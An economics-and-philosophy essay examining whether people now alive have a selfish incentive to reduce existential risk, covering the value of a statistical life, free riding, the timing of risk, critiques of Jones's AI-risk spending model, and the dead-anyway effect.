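# Self-interest as a motive for reducing existential risk

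## The question and the terms it needs

An existential risk is a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. Commonly cited examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Philosophers who want governments to reduce these risks have often appealed to the interests of people who would otherwise never be born, who could number in the trillions. Another argument appeals to the interests of people already alive. Extinction would kill them, so they seem to have a selfish reason to prevent it, whatever they think about the far future. Economics matters as much as ethics in judging how strong that reason is and how far ahead it applies.

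Most of the disagreement appears in a short exchange on the forum LessWrong, in the comments under the post *An Eternal Company*. The post proposed a firm whose managers would maximise the price of its perpetual bonds (loans that pay interest for as long as the firm survives) instead of its share price, and argued that such a firm would have a reason to reduce existential risk. One commenter did not see what this would add. Anyone who believes the risk is high, the commenter wrote, already has a strong incentive to prevent it, because otherwise they will die. The post's author agreed, but said this incentive covers only a person's own lifetime, "and possibly the lifetime of their grandchildren", while institutions can last many generations and allow people to coordinate. The reply was that an eternal company would have slightly more reason than a non-profit to prevent a distant catastrophe,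 but no more reason to prevent a near-term one.

The two sides are partly talking past each other, because the exchange runs three questions together:

- How much does a person now alive stand to lose?
- Does one person's action change the risk enough for that loss to move them?
- Who has a motive to act on risks that fall after their own death?

The commenter focuses on the size of the loss and assumes that a large loss creates a strong incentive. The author replies mainly about what happens after death. Neither says much about how little one person can do, although elsewhere in the comments the author agrees that AI safety suffers from free riding and that even eternal companies would have to coordinate with each other.

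### Stake and incentive

A person's *personal stake* is what they would lose, in their own view, if the catastrophe happened in their lifetime. For most people, the largest part of it is the rest of their life. Economists put a price on this with the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which is the most that people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. Jones (2025) notes in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* that US government agencies use roughly that figure. It implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death.

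The measure puts a price on death, but an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. A permanent global tyranny could leave most people alive and still destroy most of what humanity might have become, and studies of what people pay for safer cars cannot put a price on that loss. Jones, like most economists who model the subject, deals only with extinction.

A large stake is still not an incentive to do anything in particular. The *private incentive* to take some action is

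private incentive = (personal stake × reduction in risk that the action causes) − cost of the action

and the middle term can be tiny. Suppose an American with a stake of $10 million could, by some effort of their own, lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. That effort would buy them $10 worth of safety. It would buy the same for each of roughly 340 million other Americans, some $3.4 billion in all, and none of them would have to pay for it. Economists call something with this property a *public good*: it benefits everyone whether or not they contributed, so each person is tempted to leave the cost to others. Another reply under the LessWrong post makes the point with groceries. Everybody has an interest in affordable food, but Walmart has an interest in being the one that supplies it.

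The cost term can also outweigh a stake that the person sincerely cares about. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks*, from AI Impacts, describes someone whose project carries a 1% risk to humanity's future. This person values that future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career. On the formula above, calling off the project is worth less than a tenth of a career to them, and they may lose far more than that by doing so.

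The word "selfish" needs care here, because economists use it for two different things. Jones sets up what he calls a selfish decision problem, in which a representative person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x* so as to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V

where *u(c)* is the satisfaction from consuming now, *δ(x)* is the chance of extinction given the spending, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life and *β* shrinks that value because it comes later. The problem is selfish in that nobody's welfare after the present generation enters it. But the risk in Jones's model responds to total spending, with all *N* people spending *x* each. His answer therefore tells a country what to spend if its citizens care only about themselves and decide together. It does not tell a citizen what to do alone. The LessWrong commenter's claim was about a person who believes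 in the danger, and for that person the relevant reduction in risk is the one they can bring about by themselves.

### How much of the risk falls within a lifetime

The author's reply, that individual incentives stop at a lifetime or a little beyond, depends on when the risk falls. The *hazard* is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance that humanity gets through 40 years is 0.999 to the power of 40, or about 96%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 4%. Forty years is a reasonable estimate of a remaining lifetime (Jones uses it for a 40-year-old American). Over 1,000 years, the same hazard gives a cumulative risk of about 63%, so only about a sixteenth of the thousand-year risk falls within the lifetime of today's 40-year-old. Extending the horizon to 120 years to include grandchildren raises the cumulative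 risk to about 11%, still less than a fifth of the thousand-year total.

If the danger is steady, the author is right that most of it lies outside any one person's lifetime. The danger could instead be concentrated in the near future. Jones assumes a single episode of risk from AI, with a baseline 1% chance of extinction if nobody spends anything to prevent it and a baseline delay of ten years. The risk per year is about the same as in the steady case, but no further risk follows, so a middle-aged person has as much reason as any institution to worry about all of it. The table compares these two cases with two others, in which the coming decade is much more dangerous and some risk persists afterwards. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

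| Path of the risk | Chance of catastrophe within 40 years | Within 1,000 years | Share of the 1,000-year risk that falls in the first 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year throughout | 3.9% | 63.2% | 6% |
| 1% over the next decade, then none | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100% |
| 10% over the next decade, then 0.1% a year | 12.7% | 66.6% | 19% |
| 10% over the next decade, then 0.01% a year | 10.3% | 18.5% | 56% |

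A dangerous decade does not by itself answer the lifetime objection. If the risk is 10% over the next ten years and 0.1% a year after that, four-fifths of the thousand-year risk still falls after today's adults are dead. The objection loses most of its force only if the danger also drops sharply after the decade ends. Writers on existential risk call this hypothesis the "time of perils", and *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines how much of the case for mitigation depends on it. *An Eternal Company* accepts that its idea comes too late if catastrophe from AI is only decades away, because the company would take perhaps 100 years to grow large enough to care about existential risk.

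The 63% figure is also easy to misuse. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) lists as its first mistake counting cumulative risk when an action affects only the risk in one period. If people now alive removed the whole 0.1% hazard for the next 40 years and it then returned, the thousand-year risk would fall only from 63.2% to 61.7%. No single generation can remove the long-run danger unless it does something that lasts. This supports the author's case for institutions, since somebody has to be there in year 300. But an institution has to keep the hazard down decade after decade to reduce the total risk, and merely surviving is not enough.

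A person's decision also depends on their *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which a benefit loses value to them because it comes later. Jones uses about 1% a year. At that rate, a benefit 40 years off counts for about two-thirds as much as the same benefit today, and one 1,000 years off counts for about one part in 23,000. Part of the discount rate reflects impatience, and part reflects the chance that nobody will be there to enjoy the benefit. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) distinguish a person's own death from the extinction of the species. Parents who care about their children can partly or fully hedge against their own death, because the children live on to enjoy what their parents leave. Extinction removes this hedge because the children die too. Growiec and Prettner conclude that extinction risk is an indispensable part of the discount rate in a way that individual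 mortality is not.

### Whose survival a person cares about

Their distinction shows why "self-interest" is too loose a label. At least four motives could lead someone to spend money or effort on preventing a catastrophe:

- concern for their own survival and comfort
- care for their children and grandchildren
- care for strangers now alive
- care for people who do not yet exist

A parent asked what they would lose in a catastrophe will probably mention their children before their pension, so the personal stake, defined by what the person values, combines concern for their own survival with care for their children. Concern for one's own survival covers only one's lifetime, while care for children extends some decades beyond it. Only care for future people extends 1,000 years ahead without some further mechanism, such as an asset that its owner could sell to someone younger.

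A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit helps to separate these motives. Alexandrie and Eden restate it in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective* as a comparison of three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Someone who cares only about their own life, and who has average luck, faces no added chance of death in the first outcome, a 99% chance in the second and certain death in the third. Nearly all of their loss comes from the step between the first outcome and the second, and extinction adds only one percentage point. The proportions are the same for the total lives lost among everyone now alive. Parfit and many others nevertheless held that the step from the second outcome to the third is the greater loss, because it also removes every later generation.

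A self-interested person therefore has no special reason to worry about *extinction*. They have a reason to worry about anything likely to kill them, and a pandemic that spared one person in a hundred would be almost as bad for them. If people would pay much more to prevent the death of everyone than the death of 99%, they probably care about future people, or about the human project in some other sense. If they would pay about the same for both, their motive could be self-interest or concern for strangers, and we can't tell which from Parfit's comparison.

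Political arguments for prevention depend on the same division. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley object to basing policy on the moral importance of future generations. Many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never existed, and the premise would also commit governments to imposing extreme costs on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. An argument from the interests of living people avoids both problems. In his model, Jones adds the value that people place on the welfare of future generations to the value of their own remaining lives. He sets the added term to zero in his baseline, which isolates self-interest by assumption.

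### What each kind of evidence can detect

A cost-benefit estimate based on the VSL mainly reflects people's wish to go on living. The VSL is derived from what people give up to reduce small risks to themselves, so it leaves out future people almost entirely. It also does not measure free riding, since the person who buys a safer car gets the safety. Models of individual choice and of institutions cannot be used to detect motives, because the modeller assumes them. They show what a person with given concerns would do, and whether short-lived, selfish members could keep a long-lived institution serving its purpose.

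Laboratory experiments can get closer. In one game, a whole group loses its money unless its members contribute enough. Each player's stake, the odds and the cost of contributing are all known, so the experimenter can see whether the stake leads players to contribute or they still leave it to others. This game tests self-interest mixed with some care for the other players. A version in which a later group loses out if the current players take too much tests care for successors, because players who take less gain nothing for themselves. Players in both versions risk money rather than their lives, which limits how far the results apply to existential risk.

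Outside the laboratory, the motives are again hard to tell apart. If people save less because they expect the world to end, that shows what they believe about their own future, but not whether they would act to prevent the catastrophe. Giving up a career to campaign against the danger shows a strong motive, but it could be any of the four, or the company of like-minded people.

Inaction is even harder to interpret. The commenter's claim covered only people who believe that the risk is high, and most people may not. A commenter under another forum post, *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, argued that this makes existential risk different from an ordinary commons problem, where everyone agrees that the situation is bad and could agree to penalise those who make it worse. Where people disagree about whether the danger exists, the commenter argued, such a penalty is politically impossible.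 Another comment in the thread pointed out that disbelief can be hard to separate from self-interest, since smokers and tobacco employees were much less likely than other people to think smoking dangerous. So a person who does nothing about a catastrophe may have a weak incentive or may not believe in the danger, and the disbelief may be partly due to what they would lose by acting.

Bond prices are better evidence of what investors believe than of what motivates them. An investor who expects a catastrophe can demand more interest, or refuse to lend for long periods, without doing anything to make the catastrophe less likely. The record of long-lived organisations can show that an organisation outlasted its founders by centuries, which the author's proposal requires, but many firms and churches could have done that by looking after their own finances, without ever spending anything on a danger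 to everyone.

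## What survival is worth to people now alive, and how much of it one person can buy

The usual value of a statistical life implies that each American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which would come to $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. That is more than the country produces in a year, and it includes nothing for future generations. Richard Posner, an American judge, used the value of life to argue for spending on catastrophic risks in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), and more recent writers cite him as a precedent.

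A cost-benefit estimate depends on how much people would pay to eliminate a danger and how much of the danger a given amount of spending would remove. Nobody has measured the second quantity for any of the main existential risks, and the estimates below differ on it by a factor of twenty or more.

### Jones's model and its units

Jones starts from Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Many AI experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. The VSL-based figure of $100,000 per person supports a sacrifice of similar size. If the danger lasts 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person.

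That 6% is the value of removing the whole of a 1% risk, which no known programme would do. Jones therefore goes back to the selfish decision problem from the previous section, with its consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. The representative person does best when the last dollar is worth the same in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in extinction risk from one more dollar of safety spending, multiplied by the discounted value of the rest of the person's life. Writing *s* for the share of income that goes to safety, Jones rearranges this first-order condition into a product of three factors:

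s / (1 − s) = η × δ × [βV / (u′(c) c)]

Here *η* is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk itself, and the term in brackets is the value of remaining life as a multiple of consumption. For a rough answer, Jones takes an *η* of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a life worth 180 times annual consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). The product is 1.8%, and he concludes that spending at least that share of GDP could be optimal.

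The full model replaces the guess of 0.01 with a curve. In the baseline, no amount of spending can bring the 1% risk below 0.5%, and spending one full year's GDP would bring it to 0.75%. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He then runs 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the dangerous period. The average optimum is 8.1% of GDP, although the optimum is zero in a third of the runs, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

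The baseline result is inconsistent with Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. A selfish population would therefore be spending about four times what the added safety is worth to it.

The problem is a mismatch of units. Each period of the model lasts ten years, and Jones sets income over the whole period equal to 1, so a year's GDP is a tenth of a unit. But he enters the value of life as 180, which is its value in years of consumption. In ten-year periods it should be 18, so the model in effect counts the benefit of ten years of safety spending but the cost of only one.

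In consistent units, the rough answer becomes 0.18% of consumption a year for ten years, or about $1,000 per person in total. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gets the same total in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. He reads the rough calculation as 1% of $100,000 and marks that step with two question marks.

The correction has a larger effect on the baseline optimum, which drops to zero. Even the first dollar of safety spending, the most productive in the model, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Most of the simulated runs would also give zero. In the corrected baseline, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%, and an optimum of 15.8% requires a risk of 10%.

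Some experts believe the risk is that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected model recommends spending 8.3% of GDP. But the researchers' answers covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and weren't limited to the next ten years, so they are a poor substitute for the model's input, the risk of extinction within ten years. Jones's conclusion that a 1% risk justifies very heavy spending doesn't hold under his own assumptions about what the money would achieve, though it might for a risk several times larger.

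Jones has kept the original conclusion. The abstract of the published chapter (2025) says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, and Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts this at more than $310 billion a year. Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also make a smaller claim, that $100 billion would be easy to justify. This is about $300 for each American, so it pays for itself if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points. The corrected baseline gives a reduction of only 0.0012 points, so safety spending would have to be two and a half times as productive as Jones assumes to break even. That seems quite possible for the first $100 billion in a field that has received very little money.

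### What governments could buy

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular package of measures is worth its price to Americans, rather than what the best possible budget would be.

They define a *global catastrophe* as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Combining these gives about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. With a world population below 9 billion, each person would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such an event. An average American's risk of dying this way in the next ten years is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

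The package would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money would go on pandemic defences, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a national system for detecting unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and about the same for measures against nuclear war. They assume the whole package lowers the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

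That reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley cautiously value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, and discount the benefit at 7% a year for ten years. The package is then worth $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so counting only them, it is worth $517 billion, still more than it costs. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, which would make the benefits over five times the cost. With a more typical value of life and a 3% discount rate, the ratio of benefits to cost rises above 20.

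The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the assumed reduction in risk. If the package lowered the risk by 0.07 percentage points instead of 0.1, it would no longer be worth its cost to Americans now alive. Shulman and Thornley concede that they lack the space to defend the 0.1 figure fully. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, and they find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

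Jones's curve implies a much smaller effect. On his baseline, spending $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's GDP, would lower the risk from AI by only 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume for their package. The two estimates cover different dangers, and the first $10 billion spent on a neglected problem may achieve much more than a smooth curve suggests. Still, both sides value a life at similar amounts, so this gap accounts for most of the difference between a package that easily pays for itself and a corrected baseline in which no spending does.

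The case for pandemic defences is stronger, because they'd also help against smaller outbreaks. One estimate puts the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have happened roughly once a century, so the calculation doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event.

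### Counting everyone alive, and a planner's view

Both of these estimates count only people in the United States. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, counts everyone in the world. Person-affecting views are a family of moral views on which an outcome matters only for how it affects people who exist anyway, so creating more happy people has little or no value. Lewis examined whether preventing extinction was still worth paying for on such a view.

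Lewis roughly estimates that the 7.6 billion people alive when he wrote would each lose 32.5 years of life if everyone died tomorrow, a total of 247 billion years. He assumes a 1% chance of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and supposes that $1 billion a year would reduce that risk from 1% to 0.99%. The expected gain is about 330,000 years of life for each billion dollars. When he varies the inputs, he gets a cost per year of life between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. He concludes that this is worse value than the best global health charities but better value than extra spending on health care in rich countries.

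The comments under Lewis's post show how uncertain the inputs are. One commenter supposed a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of research would reduce this chance by a hundredth, or $125 per life saved. He compared that with $3,000 to $7,000 or more for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Another, who had helped build a model that put the cost at about £2 per year of healthy life, now thought it should be ten or a hundred times higher. A third argued that Lewis had understated the benefits, perhaps tenfold, because most measures against extinction would also prevent smaller and much more likely disasters.

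Other objections concerned what a year of life is worth. One commenter doubted that the average human life is good on balance, and said a full account should also include the animals a catastrophe would kill, many of which may have bad lives. Lewis replied that in most countries surveyed, a majority of people call themselves happy. His reply is enough for the argument from self-interest, which depends on whether people want their own lives to continue. The animals' lives are relevant only to his moral calculation.

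Lewis also points out that if only people who exist now count, the same $1 billion is worth less if it reduces the risk ten years from now, because some of those people will have died by then. The problem is worse for a person who cares only about their own life, because if they die before then, the reduction is worth nothing to them.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers how much a benevolent planner would give up to avoid extinction caused by AI. The planner would sacrifice at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate an immediate 10% risk. A patient planner would also give up a large share to prevent extinction 100 years away, which no selfish adult would pay for. These results assume that the value of extra consumption falls fairly slowly as people get richer. If it falls faster, the planner would either refuse to build the technology or give up almost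 everything to make it safe.

The planner's figures are much higher than anything Shulman and Thornley propose, but they measure something different, the value of removing the danger completely. They don't show whether any amount of spending could remove it. They also don't describe a motive that anyone has, because the planner is an imaginary decision-maker who weighs everyone's welfare and can commit the whole economy.

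### One person's share

Prevention can be a good bargain for the country without giving any one person a selfish reason to pay for it. If a $1 trillion programme cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%, and each dollar contributes equally, a gift of $10,000 lowers the risk by five in 100 billion. With the lives of 340 million Americans valued at $10 million each, that reduction is worth $170,000 to the country, or 17 times the gift, but only a twentieth of a cent to the giver.

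No plausible change to the assumptions would close a gap this large. For the donor to break even, the gift would have to be 20 million times as effective, or the donor's life would have to be valued at $200 trillion, which is more money than the donor could ever give up. People who care about their children can count several more lives, but the return is still a fraction of a cent.

This is a much worse position than people were in during Covid-19, the comparison Jones relies on. Judith Chevalier, an economist who discussed his paper, makes this point in *Existential AI risk* (2025). Someone who stayed at home in 2020 lowered their own risk more than anyone else's, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Nobody who pays for protection against extinction can get it before others do, so the 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic, much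 of it by changing their own behaviour, is weak evidence that they would voluntarily pay anything to prevent extinction.

Shulman and Thornley accept this. A safer world is in many people's interest, they write, but working for one is in few people's.

### People with unusual influence

The result is different for someone who can change the risk a lot, or who can do so without paying for it. The table applies the same calculation to five decisions by hypothetical people, using illustrative changes in risk.

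| Decision | Fall in the risk | Value of the person's own life to them | What the fall is worth to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary donor gives $10,000 | 5 in 100 billion | $10 million | $0.0005 |
| A billionaire gives $1 billion | 5 in 1 million | $100 billion | $500,000 |
| A researcher spends a career on prevention | 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $10 |
| A head of government approves a national programme | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $10,000 |
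| The head of an AI laboratory calls off a dangerous project | 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |

Even a billionaire would get back less in personal safety than they gave. The billionaire in the table would pay $1 billion to avoid a 1% chance of death, 10,000 times what Jones's average American would pay, yet a gift of $1 billion buys them only $500,000 worth of safety. A larger gift reduces the risk proportionally more, so the return per dollar stays the same. On the optimistic figures from the comment under Lewis's post, where $1 billion lowers the risk by one in a thousand, the donor would still get only ten cents' worth of safety for each dollar. On these numbers, a longer life for themselves isn't a sufficient reason for a very rich person to fund prevention, though they might have many others.

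Heads of government are in a better position because they spend other people's money. If the costs of Shulman and Thornley's package fell equally on all Americans, a president would pay about $1,200 in tax, while the safety in the table is worth $10,000 to them. The personal stake is far larger in a nuclear crisis, when one decision can change the leader's chance of dying within days by a percentage point or more.

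Their political interests can still outweigh this. Shulman and Thornley note that leaders often have selfish incentives for brinkmanship, and that politicians and regulators gain little by campaigning for measures against dangers that few voters know about. A leader who expects to lose office by raising taxes or backing down in a crisis may reasonably value that loss at more than $10,000. The president does have an advantage over an ordinary citizen, but it applies to decisions that are brought to them and gives them little reason to seek such decisions out.

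The head of an AI laboratory could have the strongest selfish motive of all, if calling off a project really removed a one-in-100 chance of extinction. Against this they would have to set the money and standing that the project might bring them, which could be worth far more than $10 million. (The hope that AI will lengthen or improve their own life is a further reason to continue, and a later section deals with it.)

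It is also doubtful that stopping would remove the risk. Gilson quotes Jones describing the competition between laboratories as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Each laboratory reasons that if it slows down, the others will carry on and the outcome will be the same. It may also believe that it is safer than its rivals. If a competitor would build the same system six months later, the one in 100 in the table shrinks towards zero. If the competitor would build it less carefully, stopping increases the danger, so concern for their own survival gives the person a reason to keep going.

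This reasoning is convenient for people who want to continue, but it isn't always wrong. Its strength depends on how close the rivals are and how much their standards differ. A laboratory well ahead of the others may gain useful time by delaying. When several laboratories are nearly level, each can do less alone and more by agreeing on limits with the rest. Jones says that AI laboratories do not take account of the risks they impose on everyone else, and suggests taxing the specialised chips they use and spending the revenue on safety. Such a tax would raise the laboratories' costs without requiring them to trust one another.

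People who earn a living from prevention are a different kind of exception. A $10 gain in personal safety could never compensate the researcher in the table for 40 years of work, but a salary can, and so can the respect of colleagues or an interesting problem. In the formula for the private incentive, these rewards reduce the cost of the action and may make it negative. But the resulting motive has almost nothing to do with the person's stake in survival. It would be just as strong if the research were useless, as long as the employer and colleagues didn't realize this. A salary also moves the free-rider problem to whoever pays it.

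### Taxes instead of gifts

People on forums that regularly discuss existential risk have made the same point about careers. They argue that if a career has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, pursuing it for selfish reasons makes little sense. About 41,000 people die on American roads each year, so the average American runs a one-in-a-million risk of dying on them every three days. Staying at home for three days would therefore add about as much to a person's own safety as such a career.

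Societies normally use taxes to pay for things that everyone wants and nobody will buy alone. A citizen who would be foolish to donate $1,200 to Shulman and Thornley's package could sensibly vote for a law that takes $1,200 from every American, themselves included, because the combined payment buys each of them about $1,570 worth of safety, even counting only people now alive. Voters don't need to care about future generations to support such a law, and an ordinary government whose members expect to leave office in a few years can collect and spend the money.

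For a danger expected within the next few decades, this seems to me the right answer to the claim that self-interest needs an eternal company to be effective.

 It works less well where the government in question shares the benefit with other countries, because nations can free ride too.

Chevalier uses asteroids to show how much governments spend. She estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on finding and deflecting them, and that this halved the risk of an impact devastating the country, a reduction of about 12 in a million over ten years. That is about $750,000 per expected American life saved, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones. Europe spends about half as much per head as the United States, in line with its lower incomes, and other countries spend almost nothing.

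In a 2023 poll that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults gave asteroid defence the highest priority for NASA and only 9% thought NASA should stay out of it, so public hostility can't explain the low figure. She suggests that people may find small probabilities hard to judge, or may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Free riding between countries is another possibility. The tenfold shortfall is approximate, because her estimate rests on a guess about how far the programme has reduced the risk and assumes that every dollar reduces the risk equally. The estimate still shows that a government bought protection that no private citizen had a selfish reason to buy, though much less of it than the VSL would justify.

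AI is a harder case than asteroids because people profit from it. A country that restrains its AI companies gives up income that its rivals may collect, and Chevalier warns that some countries might even take greater risks in response. An agreement to share the costs would help. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

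Somebody also has to put the tax on the agenda. Studying the danger, drafting the law and persuading voters are also public goods, with the same poor return to whoever supplies them. Shulman and Thornley expect this work to come from people willing to make sacrifices for others, and they think that those who care about the far future are well suited to it. Their proposal needs only a few such people, because everyone else can support the policy out of self-interest.

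## Whether believing the risk is higher strengthens the incentive

The LessWrong commenter thought that believing the risk is high is enough to give a person a strong incentive to prevent it. If so, people who believe the risk is higher should have a stronger incentive. But economic models differ on whether people will pay more or less for safety as the danger rises. A person who will probably die has less use for money, so they may pay more for each unit of risk removed. They may also pay less, because escaping one danger is worth little if another will soon kill them. Growiec and Prettner add that people who take extinction seriously become more impatient, and conclude that this weakens their incentive to prevent it.

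### The dead-anyway effect

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, gave the dead-anyway effect its name. Suppose a person with wealth *w* has a probability *p* of dying this year. Let *u(w)* be the utility of that wealth if they live and *v(w)* its utility if they die, which comes mainly from what they leave to others. Their expected utility is

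(1 − p) u(w) + p v(w)

A safety measure that lowers *p* by a small amount Δ raises expected utility by Δ × [u(w) − v(w)]. Paying a price *c* for it lowers expected utility by *c* times the average value of a dollar, (1 − p) u′(w) + p v′(w). The most the person will pay is the price at which the gain and the loss are equal, so willingness to pay per unit of risk, c/Δ, is

[u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p) u′(w) + p v′(w)]

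The numerator does not depend on *p*. The denominator falls as *p* rises as long as a dollar is worth more to the person alive than dead. If money is worthless after death, *v′* is zero and willingness to pay is proportional to 1/(1 − *p*).

The dead-anyway effect is then at its largest. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, starts from a VSL of $10 million at a 1% risk of death and finds that it can rise to at most $19.8 million at a 50% risk. On the same formula, the VSL is only $10.4 million at a 5% risk and $11 million at 10%, the two medians in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, but $99 million at 90%. The effect therefore raises the VSL only slightly for someone whose estimate goes from 1% to 10%, but greatly for someone who is nearly certain of disaster.

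These figures apply to small reductions in risk. For larger ones, Pratt and Zeckhauser describe an opposing "high-payment" effect, in which people get poorer as they buy more safety, so each further dollar is harder to give up. Hammitt calculates what a person with $60,000 would pay, assuming that the VSL rises in proportion to wealth. To cut their risk by one in 1,000, they would pay $9,210 if their starting risk were 1% and $16,900 if it were 50%. To cut it by one in 100, they would pay $48,600 and $57,700, respectively. The higher starting risk adds 84% to the payment for the small cut but only 19% to the payment for the large one, because the person has almost no money left.

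Hammitt doubts that a household with $60,000 would spend $48,600 to remove a 1% risk, since it would have to cut its housing, food and transport drastically. His doubt applies more strongly to the $100,000 per person that Jones derives from the VSL, because many Americans could pay that much only over several years.

People may not follow the logic of the effect. Pratt and Zeckhauser mention a problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun. People see less value in reducing the number of bullets from four to three than from one to none, but a rational player should pay more in the four-bullet case. Removing one of four bullets raises the chance of survival from a third to a half, so a player who counts death as zero would accept a life one-third less good in return. Removing the only bullet raises the chance from five-sixths to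 one, which would justify giving up only a sixth. If people think about catastrophes in the same way, they will prefer eliminating a small danger to slightly reducing a large one.

### Insurance, heirs and extinction

Pratt and Zeckhauser assume that people cannot buy insurance against being at high risk. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, drop that assumption and find that the result depends on whether the person has heirs.

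A person without heirs can put all their savings into an annuity, which pays only if they survive. The seller can divide the money of buyers who die between those who survive, so if half the buyers die, each survivor gets back twice what they put in. A higher risk of death therefore makes survivors richer. Willingness to pay for safety still rises with the risk, but now because richer people give up a dollar more readily.

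Someone whose family lives on their salary may value a dollar more if they die, because the salary will stop. In the formula, *v′* is then larger than *u′*, so willingness to pay instead falls as the risk rises. Breyer and Felder call this the constrained-bequest effect when it happens because the person cannot buy life insurance. It can also happen with perfect insurance, if the person wants to leave more than their savings and has to use part of their income to do so.

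The evidence on ordinary risks is mixed. Breyer and Felder cite a 1987 questionnaire study in which most comparisons showed higher bids at lower starting risks, and a 2001 study of panel data that found no significant effect of age or recent hospital stays on the value of an extra dollar. By contrast, Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif (2018), in *Mortality Risk, Insurance, and the Value of Life*, calculate that treatment can be worth up to five times as much as prevention, even when both extend a person's life by the same amount. Their figure comes from a model applied to data on people's finances and health over the life cycle, so it measures what people would gain from treatment, not what they choose to pay for it.

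Extinction is simpler than any of these cases. It leaves no heirs to receive a bequest, no insurer to pay a claim and no surviving annuity holders to share the money of the dead. Let *M* be the chance of extinction this year, *m* the chance that the person dies of something else if there is no extinction, and *z* the utility of the outcome in which everyone dies, which no amount of money can change. The same derivation as before gives a willingness to pay per unit of extinction risk of

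[(1 − m) u(w) + m v(w) − z] / {(1 − M) [(1 − m) u′(w) + m v′(w)]}

*M* appears only in the term (1 − M), so willingness to pay rises with the risk of extinction regardless of the person's family or insurance. A parent with too little life insurance might pay less to remove each unit of ordinary risk as that risk rose, but would still pay more to remove each unit of extinction risk as extinction risk rose. The constrained-bequest effect is therefore a good objection to the dead-anyway effect for risks such as car accidents and heart disease, but not for extinction.

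The timing of the catastrophe matters more. The formula covers a single year and treats money as useless if the catastrophe comes. Someone who expects extinction in ten years still has ten years to enjoy their money, so giving it up is nearly as big a sacrifice for them as for anyone else. The effect is at full strength only when the danger is close, as in a nuclear crisis.

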